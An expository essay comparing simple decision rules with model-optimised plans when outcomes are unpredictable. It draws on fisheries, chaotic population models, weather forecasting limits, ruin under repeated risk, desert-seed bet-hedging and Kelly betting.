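# Simple rules for avoiding catastrophe when outcomes are unpredictable

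## Rules, plans, environments and catastrophes

Many decisions depend on a future that nobody can forecast. A fishing authority sets this year's catch without knowing how many young fish will survive the winter, and a city builds a flood wall to last a century without knowing how far the sea will rise. Decision makers can build a model and carry out whatever plan scores best in it. Or they can follow a simple rule that depends little on forecasts and seldom ends in disaster, even if it earns less in years when the forecast would have been right. Research on this choice is spread across several disciplines. Psychologists have asked how people decide well with little information, economists and ecologists have compared rules for investing and harvesting, and philosophers have asked what is rational when nobody can supply probabilities.

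Managing a fish stock shows the difference between a plan and a rule. Suppose an authority controls all the fishing in a bay. It can hire biologists to model how the stock grows and breeds, then use the model and this year's survey to compute the yearly catches that would bring in the most money over the coming decades. Or it can ban fishing in any year when the survey puts the stock below a set level. The calculated catch changes every year with the survey, the price of fish, the water temperature and whatever else the biologists have included. The rule only requires comparing one number from the survey with the set level. It is a threshold rule, meaning that a fixed action follows when an observed quantity crosses a set level. Somebody still has to choose the level, possibly with the help of a model, and decide how much the boats may take when the stock is above it.

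### Heuristics, optimised plans and environments

A heuristic, or simple rule, is a decision procedure that takes few steps and uses little of the available information. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophical paper on how organisations decide, gives the example of a shopper who wants an apple that is ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and under three dollars a pound. The shopper looks at the apples one at a time and buys the first that meets all four conditions. This procedure is called satisficing, and the economist Herbert Simon described it in 1955. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, divide such procedures into a search rule (what to look at, and in what order), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (how to choose). In the bay, the authority looks at the stock survey, stops there, and compares the figure with the set level.

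The definition of a heuristic should not include how well it performs. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, and they treat performance in an uncertain world as an empirical matter. Neth and Gigerenzer's narrower definition covers only tools for decisions that are "accurate and robust under conditions of uncertainty". Under that definition, a rule that fails is not a heuristic, so the claim that heuristics are robust is true by definition. Under the broader definition, evidence could refute that claim.

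An optimised plan is the course of action that scores best according to a particular model of the situation. Harry Markowitz's method for dividing savings among investments is an example. The investor estimates each asset's average return, how much each return varies and how the returns move together, then computes the division that gives the highest profit for a given amount of variation. The heuristic for the same problem is to split the money equally among the N assets on offer, so that each receives 1/N. Neth and Gigerenzer note that Markowitz himself used this rule instead of his own model.

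Decision theorists often score options by expected utility. If option $A_i$ leads to outcome $o_j$ with probability $p_{i,j}$, and $u(o_j)$ measures how desirable that outcome is, then

$$EU(A_i)=\sum_j u(o_j)\,p_{i,j}$$

and the best option is the one with the largest sum. It is best relative to the outcomes, probabilities and utilities that somebody wrote down.

The environment is the set of conditions, known or unknown, that determine what an action leads to. For the apple shopper, it includes the fruit on the shelf, the prices and the distance to the next shop. Satisficing works well when most apples are decent, but if every apple is bruised, the shopper searches the whole shelf and leaves with nothing. For the bay, the environment includes the water temperature, the predators, how honestly the crews report their catches, and things nobody has measured. An optimised plan is based on a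 description of the environment, which may differ from the actual conditions the fish live in.

Rules and plans do not cover every way of deciding. Gutfraind (2023) writes in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* that the two main approaches recognised in decision theory are probabilistic models and cognitive heuristics, but that engineers and public planners also rely on robust design and contingency planning, which seem to fit neither. A harbour does something similar when it buys boats that can switch to another species. Approaches can also be combined, as when an authority uses a model once to find a good stock level for its rule and then stops using the model.

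### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is a loss so large or irreversible that later gains cannot make up for it. Stanford University's *Stanford scholar suggests how evolution wired us for "irrational" decisions* gives the example of hunters who go after rare big game. They may bring home more calories when they succeed, but their households could go hungry when they fail. If a household starves, a later successful hunt cannot help it. A catastrophe that ends the process in this way is called ruin, and the standard examples are bankruptcy and extinction.

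Philosophers and economists disagree about how to define a catastrophe. A train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people in 2000, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Road traffic killed 552 people in the country in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, uses this contrast to test rival definitions. The philosopher Martin Peterson defines an outcome as catastrophic for someone if its utility for that person is at or below some threshold *n*. Among risks with the same expected number of deaths, Keeney ranks those with more deaths at a lower probability as more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Posner requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems disconnected from the events before it.

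Peterson's threshold is the most useful of the three for comparing rules with plans. Keeney's definition needs exact probabilities, which, as Stefánsson points out, nobody has for many of the dangers that people usually call catastrophic. Posner's requirement of suddenness would exclude a fish stock that dwindles over thirty years until too few fish remain to breed. But to apply Peterson's threshold, somebody must decide what counts as one outcome. Stefánsson gives the example of a higher speed limit that causes 155 extra road deaths over four months. One might count those deaths together, because one decision caused them, and call the total a catastrophe although no single crash was one. The same reasoning applies to the bay, where a single catch policy produces many years of slightly excessive fishing.

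"Irreversible" also needs a definition. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, but that sense is too broad to distinguish one loss from another. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, gives a more useful reading, in which a loss is irreversible if nothing anyone can do afterwards restores the earlier state, or if what they can do is not enough. A poor season's income is lost for good, but a better season can replace the money. The loss of a stock that no longer breeds is irreversible in this second sense.

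Whether a loss is a catastrophe also depends on who bears it. If a bay runs out of fish, the town that depends on it may be ruined, while shoppers in the capital buy another kind of fish. A rule can therefore protect one party from catastrophe and leave another exposed. For example, closing the bay to fishing for five years might save the stock but bankrupt the crews.

### Four states of knowledge

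How far anyone can trust a plan depends on what the planner knows. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in Stefánsson's example of Russian roulette with one loaded chamber out of six. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them, though they may still be sure that one outcome is more likely than another without being able to say by how much.

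*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes a real case, the flood wall along the Thames in London. Planners wanted improvements that would last for a century, but climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. Too low a wall would leave historic parts of the city open to flooding, and too high a wall would waste billions of pounds.

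Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possible consequences. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness can therefore come from absent-mindedness as well as from gaps in the science of the day. Their main illustration is a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. In Australia in the 1920s the moth did destroy the cactus, but other introduced species there turned out worse. People can also be unaware of good consequences. When Iceland's decision-makers built their first hydropower plant in 1904, they did not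 know one of the best reasons for it, that it would do far less harm to the climate than burning coal.

All four states can arise in the bay.

| State of knowledge | In the bay |
|---|---|
| Risk | A long record shows how often poor breeding years occur |
| Uncertainty | Everyone knows that poor breeding years occur, but no reliable figure exists for how often |
| Deep uncertainty | Biologists disagree about what drives breeding, and crews and conservationists disagree about how bad an empty bay would be |
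| Unawareness | A parasite arrives that nobody had thought of |

Authors draw these distinctions differently. Stefánsson uses "risk" for any chance of an undesirable outcome, whether or not anyone knows the probability. Neth and Gigerenzer call everything beyond measurable risk "uncertainty" and describe it as "unknown unknowns". Grouping these cases together hides a difference that matters for choosing rules. An authority that fears a run of poor years, but cannot say how likely it is, can still compare how each policy would fare if the run came. It cannot do this for a parasite it has never imagined, and can only suspect that its list of threats is incomplete.

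### Two meanings of "chaotic"

Much of the business literature on simple rules concerns situations that are chaotic in the everyday sense of disorderly and fast-moving. Kathleen Eisenhardt and colleagues studied firms in "high-velocity" settings, where managers must make good decisions quickly, and found that these firms collected their own rules. The examples in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* include Akamai Technologies, which required its customer service staff to answer every question on the first call or email, and Oticon, which required managers to cancel a project whenever a key team member chose to move to another project.

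In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed laws, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Such a system need not be hurried or untidy. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, can behave chaotically with only two moving parts. A restaurant kitchen on a Saturday evening is frantic, but it may not be chaotic in this sense, since much the same evening may happen every week.

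Simple rules might help in both settings, for unrelated reasons. The cook lacks time, so more staff or a faster calculation would help. With the pendulum, extra time helps little, because no measurement of the starting position is perfect and the error soon makes the forecast useless. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, lists such intrinsic limits to predictability in complex systems among the sources of deep uncertainty. But chaos does not always create deep uncertainty. It can rule out a forecast of the fish stock in one distant year and still leave the long-run frequency of good and bad years measurable, in which case the authority faces ordinary risk.

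### Three claims about simple rules

People who recommend simple rules for an unpredictable world tend to treat three separate claims as one, saying that such rules are easier to carry out, work in more environments, and seldom end in disaster. Any one of these can be true of a rule while another is false.

Cisco had a rule that it would buy only companies with at most 75 employees, at least 75% of whom were engineers. The rule is easy to apply, but *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* notes that it would suit few other firms, since a restaurant chain, for example, doesn't need so many engineers. The paper distinguishes a rule's domain of applicability, the problems to which it can coherently be applied, from its domain of rationality, the problems in which applying it would be sensible. A rule's ease of use is weak evidence of how wide its domain of rationality is.

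Satisficing applies widely but can be hard for a group to use. Researchers have discussed it favourably for foraging, learning new skills and academic research. A single shopper can quickly settle on an acceptable apple, but a committee may argue for months over what would be acceptable, or even over which qualities should count. How easy a rule is to use therefore depends on the user as well as the rule. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by watching it and running so as to keep the viewing angle constant. This is easy for a person, but Neth and Gigerenzer wrote in 2015 that robots still could not track a moving object against a noisy background.

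A rule that works in many environments can also end in disaster. Suppose the authority allows the same catch every year. The rule is easy to apply, and it would score well on a count of the environments in which it works, since it may provide a decent living in rich years, average years and an occasional poor one. But in a long run of poor breeding years, the boats take the same number of fish from a shrinking stock, so the share they take rises every year until no fish are left.

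A ban on all fishing, by contrast, can never cause overfishing, but it brings in no fish in any environment. A rule that aims at safety can also be hard to follow. "The Paralyzing Principle" (Regulation, 2002) summarizes the Precautionary Principle as a rule to avoid steps that create a risk of harm until clear evidence establishes safety. The rule is short, but an official must decide how much risk counts and how clear the evidence has to be before applying it. The article also notes that the principle's many definitions are not all compatible.

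*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* lists three usual defences of heuristics: they save effort with little loss of quality, people often lack the ability to carry out anything more complicated, and in some situations they give better answers than a complex method, even when effort is not a concern. The first two support the claim that rules are easy to use. The third supports the claim that they work well, at least in the environments where someone has tested them. None of the three addresses disaster, and a rule with the best average record may still have the worst single failure.

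Each claim about the stock-level rule needs separate support. The rule is easy to follow if the authority can count fish and keep the boats in harbour. Whether it suits many bays depends on how differently their stocks breed. How well it protects against collapse depends on the level chosen and the accuracy of the survey. If the survey counts too many fish, the boats will go on fishing after the stock has fallen below that level.

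## What chaos makes unpredictable and what it leaves predictable

The usual argument for simple rules is that computing the best action is wasted effort if nobody can tell what an action will lead to. Chaos only partly supports this argument, because it rules out some forecasts, even when the laws are fixed and fully known, but leaves others possible. A one-line equation for a fish population shows which forecasts fail and which still work.

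### An error that doubles every week

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond of fish that breed so fast that each week brings a new generation. Write $x_t$ for the number of fish in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The next week's value is

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

A very small stock grows almost fourfold in a week, and a crowded one collapses. A pond that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02 over the next four weeks. Nothing here is random, so anyone who knew the starting value exactly could compute the stock in every later week.

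Suppose a second pond starts at 0.300001. After ten weeks, the two ponds still differ by at most about a thousandth. In week 16 they are at 0.58 and 0.51, and in week 20 they are at 0.94 and 0.03, one nearly full and the other nearly empty.

A change of variable shows why. If $x=\sin^2\theta$, then $4x(1-x)=4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta=\sin^2 2\theta$, so every week doubles the angle $\theta$ and any error in it. The error in $x$ also doubles on average, but one week can multiply it by as much as four when the pond is nearly empty or nearly full, and can shrink it when the pond is about half full. An error of one millionth therefore reaches 0.1 when $2^n=100{,}000$, which takes about 17 weeks (the two ponds above took 18). Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measuring the starting stock a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about ten weeks.

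The Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average rate at which the logarithm of a tiny error grows:

$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ln\left|f'(x_t)\right|$$

Here $f'(x)=4(1-2x)$ is the slope of the equation at $x$, and its size is the factor by which one week multiplies a tiny error. For the pond, $\lambda=\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per week. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) defines the Lyapunov time as $1/\lambda$, the time it takes for the distance between two nearby starts to grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. For the pond, this is roughly a week and a half.

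The prediction horizon follows from the same reasoning. If $\delta_0$ is the error at the start and $\Delta$ is the largest error the user can tolerate, the forecast is good until about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, even large improvements in measurement extend it only slightly. The horizon also depends on how much error the user can tolerate. An authority that can accept an error of 0.2 gets a week more than one that needs 0.1. The formula holds only while errors are small, because an error stops growing once it is comparable to the whole range of the system.

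### What a forecaster can still know about the pond

After 20 weeks, a forecaster whose starting value was off by a millionth can't predict how many fish there are, but some things remain certain or nearly certain. The stock stays between 0 and 1, which would tell an engineer how large a tank to build. For almost every starting value, the long-run share of weeks in which the stock is below a level $c$ settles at $(2/\pi)\arcsin\sqrt{c}$. The stock is therefore below a tenth of the pond's capacity in about 20% of weeks and below a hundredth in about 6%. A pond keeper can plan for shortages this frequent, even though nobody can predict whether week 40 will be one of them.

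A crash can also be predicted from the equation. The stock can fall from above 0.1 to below it only from a value above 0.974, and it can reach such a value only from between about 0.42 and 0.58. A half-full pond is therefore a sign of a crash two weeks later, as in the run from 0.54 to 0.99 to 0.02. Spotting this sign requires only a recent count, not a long forecast. This matters for threshold rules, which also act on a recent count. Using such counts to control a chaotic population is a further problem. Inaccurate counts are also a problem, because they can't distinguish a pond at 0.41 from one at 0.43, on the other side of the 0.42 boundary.

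Real systems are rarely this predictable. Frigg and colleagues point out that the climate is not stationary, so it may not have fixed long-run frequencies for forecasters to rely on. Warning signs are also harder to find in a system with millions of variables than in one with a single variable.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave sensitive dependence its popular name, the butterfly effect, with a 1972 talk about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas. In 1969 he had raised a more serious worry, that there might be a limit to how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, however good the measurements. The pond has no such limit, because every thousandfold improvement in measurement adds another ten weeks to the forecast. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might be different because it has motions of many sizes and the small ones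 change fastest, so an error the size of a thundercloud doubles much sooner than an error the size of a continent. Each improvement in measurement then adds less time than the last. If the first added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total would never reach eight days.

How far ahead weather can be forecast is still an open question. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled in five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the limit. More recent estimates are slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the starting error of current forecasts to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes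 to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers treated one run of a detailed model as the real atmosphere and used a second run to predict it. The errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days.

Vonich and Hakim's result goes well beyond these. They used GraphCast, a weather model trained on past records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state of the atmosphere to bring the forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the error ten days ahead by 86% on average. In 61 cases they extended the adjustment to 32 days, and the adjusted forecasts still beat unadjusted ones at 33 days.

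Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustment used the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a second learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days. Much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for flaws in GraphCast. They have shown that, for at least one model, some starting states give useful forecasts very far ahead, but not whether anyone can find such a state before the weather occurs.

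Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They found that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect in Lorenz's stronger sense. Tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in models built from physical equations, but in learned models they grow more slowly, at a rate that does not depend on how small they are. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, which learned from finer time steps, shows something much closer to the butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for 2.0 days.

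They got the same pattern from a set of equations that Lorenz devised, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a model trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the equations themselves. GraphCast works on a coarse grid in six-hour steps, so the 33 days may partly reflect errors growing more slowly in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere.

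A description of the large patterns can stay useful for longer if it leaves out detail. This detail is real, unlike the accidents in past data that an overfitted model fits, but it is also where errors grow fastest. Leaving it out may make catastrophes harder to forecast. The learned models forecast ordinary weather very well but do badly on "gray swans", extremes without precedent in their records, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small motions are part of the cause. They also suggest that models trained to run backwards in time might help find what comes before the rarest extremes, though they have not yet shown this.

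### When the model is slightly wrong

A forecaster who knows the right equation but not the exact starting value can handle that uncertainty well by running the equation from many possible starting values and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues argue that this method fails when the equation itself is slightly wrong.

In their story an apprentice forecaster believes that the pond follows $4x(1-x)$. The true law is

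$$x_{t+1}=0.9\cdot 4x_t(1-x_t)+0.32\,x_t(1-2x_t^2+x_t^3)$$

The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph, and their predictions for the next week never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values consistent with one measurement, ran them through both equations, and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the apprentice gave high probability to outcomes that did not happen and almost none to those that did. When the researchers repeated this from 2,048 random starts, the apprentice's probabilities were roughly right in about a quarter of them and about as wrong as in the first case in almost half.

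The apprentice then opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the stock will be in four weeks later, a lead time at which his probabilities still look good. He sets the payout for each bin at one divided by his probability for it. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. They know nothing that he doesn't, and each stakes a tenth of their money whenever his probability falls within a certain band. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their starting money. Across the 2,048 starts, a casino with £1,000,000 usually goes bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasts more than 40.

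The doubling rule explains much of this. An error of 0.005 in the first week would grow to 0.64 by the eighth if it doubled every week. An error in the equation therefore behaves like an error in measurement, except that the equation adds a new error every week, and counting the fish more accurately does not reduce these errors.

Frigg and colleagues draw a conclusion much broader than the example. They say that even the slightest error in the form of a nonlinear model's equations undermines the use of its probabilities for decisions. They also say that anyone who uses such a model should first show that it is structurally stable, meaning roughly that small changes to the equations change its behaviour only a little. They call the danger the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson introduced in 2013, after a less conspicuous relative of the butterfly.

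Nabergall and colleagues reject the general claim. Structural stability is very demanding, because a single badly behaved equation nearby is enough to destroy it. Its absence therefore does not show that most nearby equations give bad predictions, or how bad those predictions are. The solar system lacks it, yet astronomers predict the planets very well. Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the apprentice's equation is close to the truth in any useful sense. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to an equation like the pond's changes the result after one step by as little as one likes. Equations within 0.005 of the pond's can therefore behave in almost any way, and finding one that ruins a casino shows little about the errors that scientists actually make. They advise looking at the evidence for each model separately.

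Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail, so the dispute continues. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer take a middle position in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*. They argue that statisticians have many tools for handling doubt about a model, but that climate models remain a hard case.

Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger case on the general claim. Every weather model has errors, and the good ones are still useful for more than a week. But their theorem also supports the practical warning they are replying to. If equations that agree closely for one step can do almost anything later, then a close fit one step ahead is weak evidence of accuracy eight steps ahead. They also accept that model error can matter more than the butterfly effect. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy, the European forecasting centre's model predicted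 that the storm would hit New York, while the American one predicted that it would head out to sea. For a city deciding whether to prepare, that difference mattered more than any uncertainty about the starting state. A planner needs a record of how well the model has predicted as far ahead as the plan runs, and for a plan that runs for decades there may be no such record.

### From unpredictability to a simple rule

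None of this yet favours a simple rule. In *Lawful Uncertainty*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the point with an old psychology experiment. People had to guess the colour of the next card in a random sequence in which 70% of the cards were blue. Guessing blue every time is right 70% of the time, but most people mixed their guesses roughly in proportion to the colours. Somebody who guesses blue 70% of the time is right in only $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ of cases. Even when they earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials, people chose the more common colour only 76% of the time, which earns about $30 on average, against $35 for choosing it every time.

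Yudkowsky concludes that a disorderly world is no reason to choose randomly or less rigorously. His example also gives no reason to prefer simple rules to optimised plans, because in this case they are the same. "Always guess blue" is a very simple rule, but it is also the plan that anyone who knew that 70% of the cards were blue would reach by maximising expected utility.

Suppose the experimenter also charges a dollar for every red card that a player calls blue. Always guessing blue now loses 26.5 cents a card on average, and always guessing red gains 1.5 cents. Always guessing red is now the better rule because the losses have changed, although the cards are exactly as unpredictable as before.

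Similarly, chaos rules out only the first of three optimised plans for fishing the pond. The first plan fixes the catch for week 40 today, which requires a forecast far beyond the horizon. The second works out next week's catch from this week's count, so it needs a forecast of only one week, which chaos barely affects. The third could use only the long-run frequencies.

People manage very well in unpredictable systems by following rules of thumb, and *A beginner's guide to crossing the road* (van der Merwe and Broadbent, 2024) builds a theory of successful action on this fact. But it distinguishes acting in a system from acting on it. A pedestrian can cross safely without a model of the city's traffic. She only wants to reach the other side, and whether she will is quite predictable even if the traffic as a whole is not. A planner who adds a lane to a motorway is trying to change the traffic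 itself, and may find that more cars come to fill it. The fishing authority, like the planner, is trying to change the system, so the pedestrian's success is weak evidence that a rule of thumb will work equally well for the authority.

To get from "nobody can predict the outcome" to "follow a simple rule", one needs at least these further premises:

1. The best choice depends on the part of the future that nobody can forecast.
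2. The planner can't get round this by planning again after each new observation, or by relying on long-run frequencies.
3. The rule depends only on things that people can still observe or predict.
4. The rule's mistakes, above all its worst ones, cost less than the plan's.
5. All this holds in the environments that may really occur, including some that nobody has tested.

Chaos can help establish the first premise, and model error can help establish the second. The other three premises need separate evidence, and they are even harder to establish when a planner can't list the possible outcomes.

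The casino's largest losses came from offering long odds on events to which the model wrongly gave low probabilities. Frigg and colleagues tried a simple remedy of treating no event as less likely than a fixed floor. Two gamblers still won money with a floor of 0.05, one with 0.1, and none with 0.2. With a floor of 0.2, the casino never pays more than five times the stake, so the apprentice limits his worst loss on any bet without having to know where his equation is wrong. He still uses the equation's probabilities when they are above the floor. But shorter odds make his casino less attractive, and a floor of 1 would keep him safe from losses but leave him without customers. Frigg and colleagues chose 0.2 by testing floors against the true equation for the pond, which a real casino owner or fishing authority would not have.

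## Why irreversible losses change which choice is best

After the apprentice's casino went bankrupt, it could not win its money back, however good the later bets might have been. When some losses are permanent, even a decision-maker who knows every probability exactly can do badly by choosing the option with the best average result. The problem therefore does not depend on chaos or model errors.

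### A small risk taken many times

Suppose that each round of an activity carries an independent 1% chance of ruin. The chance of surviving $n$ rounds is $0.99^n$, which is about 90% for ten rounds, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. For any small fixed risk $p$, the chance is close to $e^{-pn}$, so it is about 37% after $1/p$ rounds. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a risk of one in ten thousand. Someone who takes this risk once will almost certainly survive, but their chance of surviving it 10,000 times is only about 37%.

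An investment can have a high average return even though most investors eventually lose everything. Suppose it multiplies an investor's money by 1.1 in 99% of rounds and wipes it out in the other 1%. The average gain is 8.9% a round, and after 100 rounds the average investor has about 5,000 times the starting sum. But 63% of investors have nothing, and the remaining 37% have nearly 14,000 times their starting sum.

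Heino, Proverbio and colleagues (2024) argue in *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* that people overlook risks that build up over repeated exposures when they consider one exposure at a time. The harm from a single cigarette, for example, is negligible. They use this to defend loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Psychologists often call it a bias, but Heino and colleagues think it is sensible where losses can build up to ruin. Their argument is a reason to expect loss aversion to help in some environments, but it doesn't justify turning down small bets that could never lead to ruin.

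Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first round and halves in every later round, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. The chance of eventual ruin is therefore a strong reason to avoid a policy that takes the same risk every year, such as a fixed catch in the bay, but a much weaker reason to avoid a risk that people take once or learn to reduce.

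### Why the average misleads when growth multiplies

Losses that fall short of ruin can also do lasting damage, because later growth starts from a smaller base. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, describe a coin game in which heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. One head and one tail together multiply the money by 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, even though the average factor of 1.05 makes the game look favourable.

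A player who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds ends with about $13,000 on average. The median player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, ends with 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

If $r_t$ is the factor in round $t$, a player's money after $n$ rounds is $W_n=W_0\,r_1r_2\cdots r_n$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

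$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln r_t\;\longrightarrow\;E[\ln r]$$

When the rounds are independent, the average of the logarithms approaches its expected value, so in the long run the money is multiplied by about $e^{E[\ln r]}$ per round. This is the geometric mean of the possible factors, which for the coin game is $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.95$. If any possible factor is zero, the geometric mean is zero, however large the others are.

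None of this applies when gains and losses add up instead of multiplying. A player who is equally likely to win $50 or lose $40 each round, however much she has, gains $5 a round on average, and over many rounds her actual gain per round comes close to that. This is true only if she can keep playing when her money runs out. Otherwise a few early losses can ruin her and end the game.

### Seeds that wait

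A desert plant faces the same problem with its seeds. The biologist Dan Cohen modeled this case in the 1960s, and *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* (Law and Xue, 2023) describes his model. Each year is good or bad, and no cue shows in advance which it will be. In the simplest version, good and bad years are equally likely, a seed that germinates leaves five seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and dormant seeds always survive.

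If a fraction $q$ of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the seed bank by $(1-q)+5q=1+4q$ and a bad year multiplies it by $1-q$. The average factor, $1+1.5q$, is highest when every seed germinates. The long-run factor is

$$G(q)=\sqrt{(1+4q)(1-q)}$$

and it is highest when $4(1-q)=1+4q$, which gives $q=0.375$.

| Share that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Average factor | Long-run factor |
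|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16.7% | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest average number of descendants next year, but it dies out in the first bad year. After ten years, the average is more than 9,500 descendants per seed, but this comes entirely from the 1-in-1,024 chance that all ten years are good. If 75% of the seeds germinate each year, the plant avoids extinction, but its population doesn't grow in the long run, even though its average yearly growth factor is above 2.

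Biologists call strategies that make reproductive success less variable but lower on average bet-hedging. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, delayed germination is the classic example, and researchers have clearly demonstrated it in the Sonoran Desert. Law and Xue also cite evidence that plants germinate a smaller share of their seeds where local conditions vary more.

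Holding seeds back helps when the coming year is unpredictable, but being able to predict it would help more. With a perfect forecast, all the seeds would germinate in good years and none in bad ones, and the seed bank would grow by a factor of 2.24 a year. Law and Xue found that a seed's age can serve as a poor but useful substitute for a forecast. In their simulations, bad years came in spells of about five, and a population grew faster if the chance of germinating depended on a seed's age, because the surviving seeds had tended to wait out a spell. When each year was independent of the last, age carried no information, and it was best for a constant fraction of seeds to germinate.

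Fast long-run growth does not guarantee survival. With 37.5% germinating, eight bad years in a row would reduce 1,000 seeds to 23. At this fraction, the average value of 1 divided by the seed bank's size stays constant from year to year, since $0.5/2.5+0.5/0.625=1$, so the chance of the seed bank ever falling to a tenth of its starting size is between 6% and 10%. The risk can be higher in real populations. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a rare plant, *Astragalus holmgreniorum*, whose population grows by about 9% a year on average but still has a 47% chance of falling below 200 plants within 50 years, because a run of bad years can stop the plants from refilling the seed bank. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* likewise concludes that the geometric mean alone does not predict when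 bet-hedging is an advantage. A planner who wants the fastest growth may therefore choose differently from one who wants the smallest chance of collapse.

### Kelly's bets

In 1956 John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet. If the gambler wins with probability $p$ and a win pays $r$ times the stake, *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* gives the best fraction of her money to stake as

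$$f^*=p-\frac{1-p}{r}$$

A win multiplies her money by $1+rf$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. With $r=4$, these are the two factors for the desert plant, so germinating a seed is the same as betting it at four-to-one odds. When a win and a loss are equally likely, Kelly's formula gives $0.5-0.5/4=0.375$, the same 37.5%.

For a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, the formula reduces to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance of winning, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of her money each time, and in the long run her money will grow by about 2% a bet. Staking everything gives her an average gain of 20% a bet, but the first loss ruins her. If she stakes 40%, twice Kelly's fraction, her money slowly shrinks in the long run.

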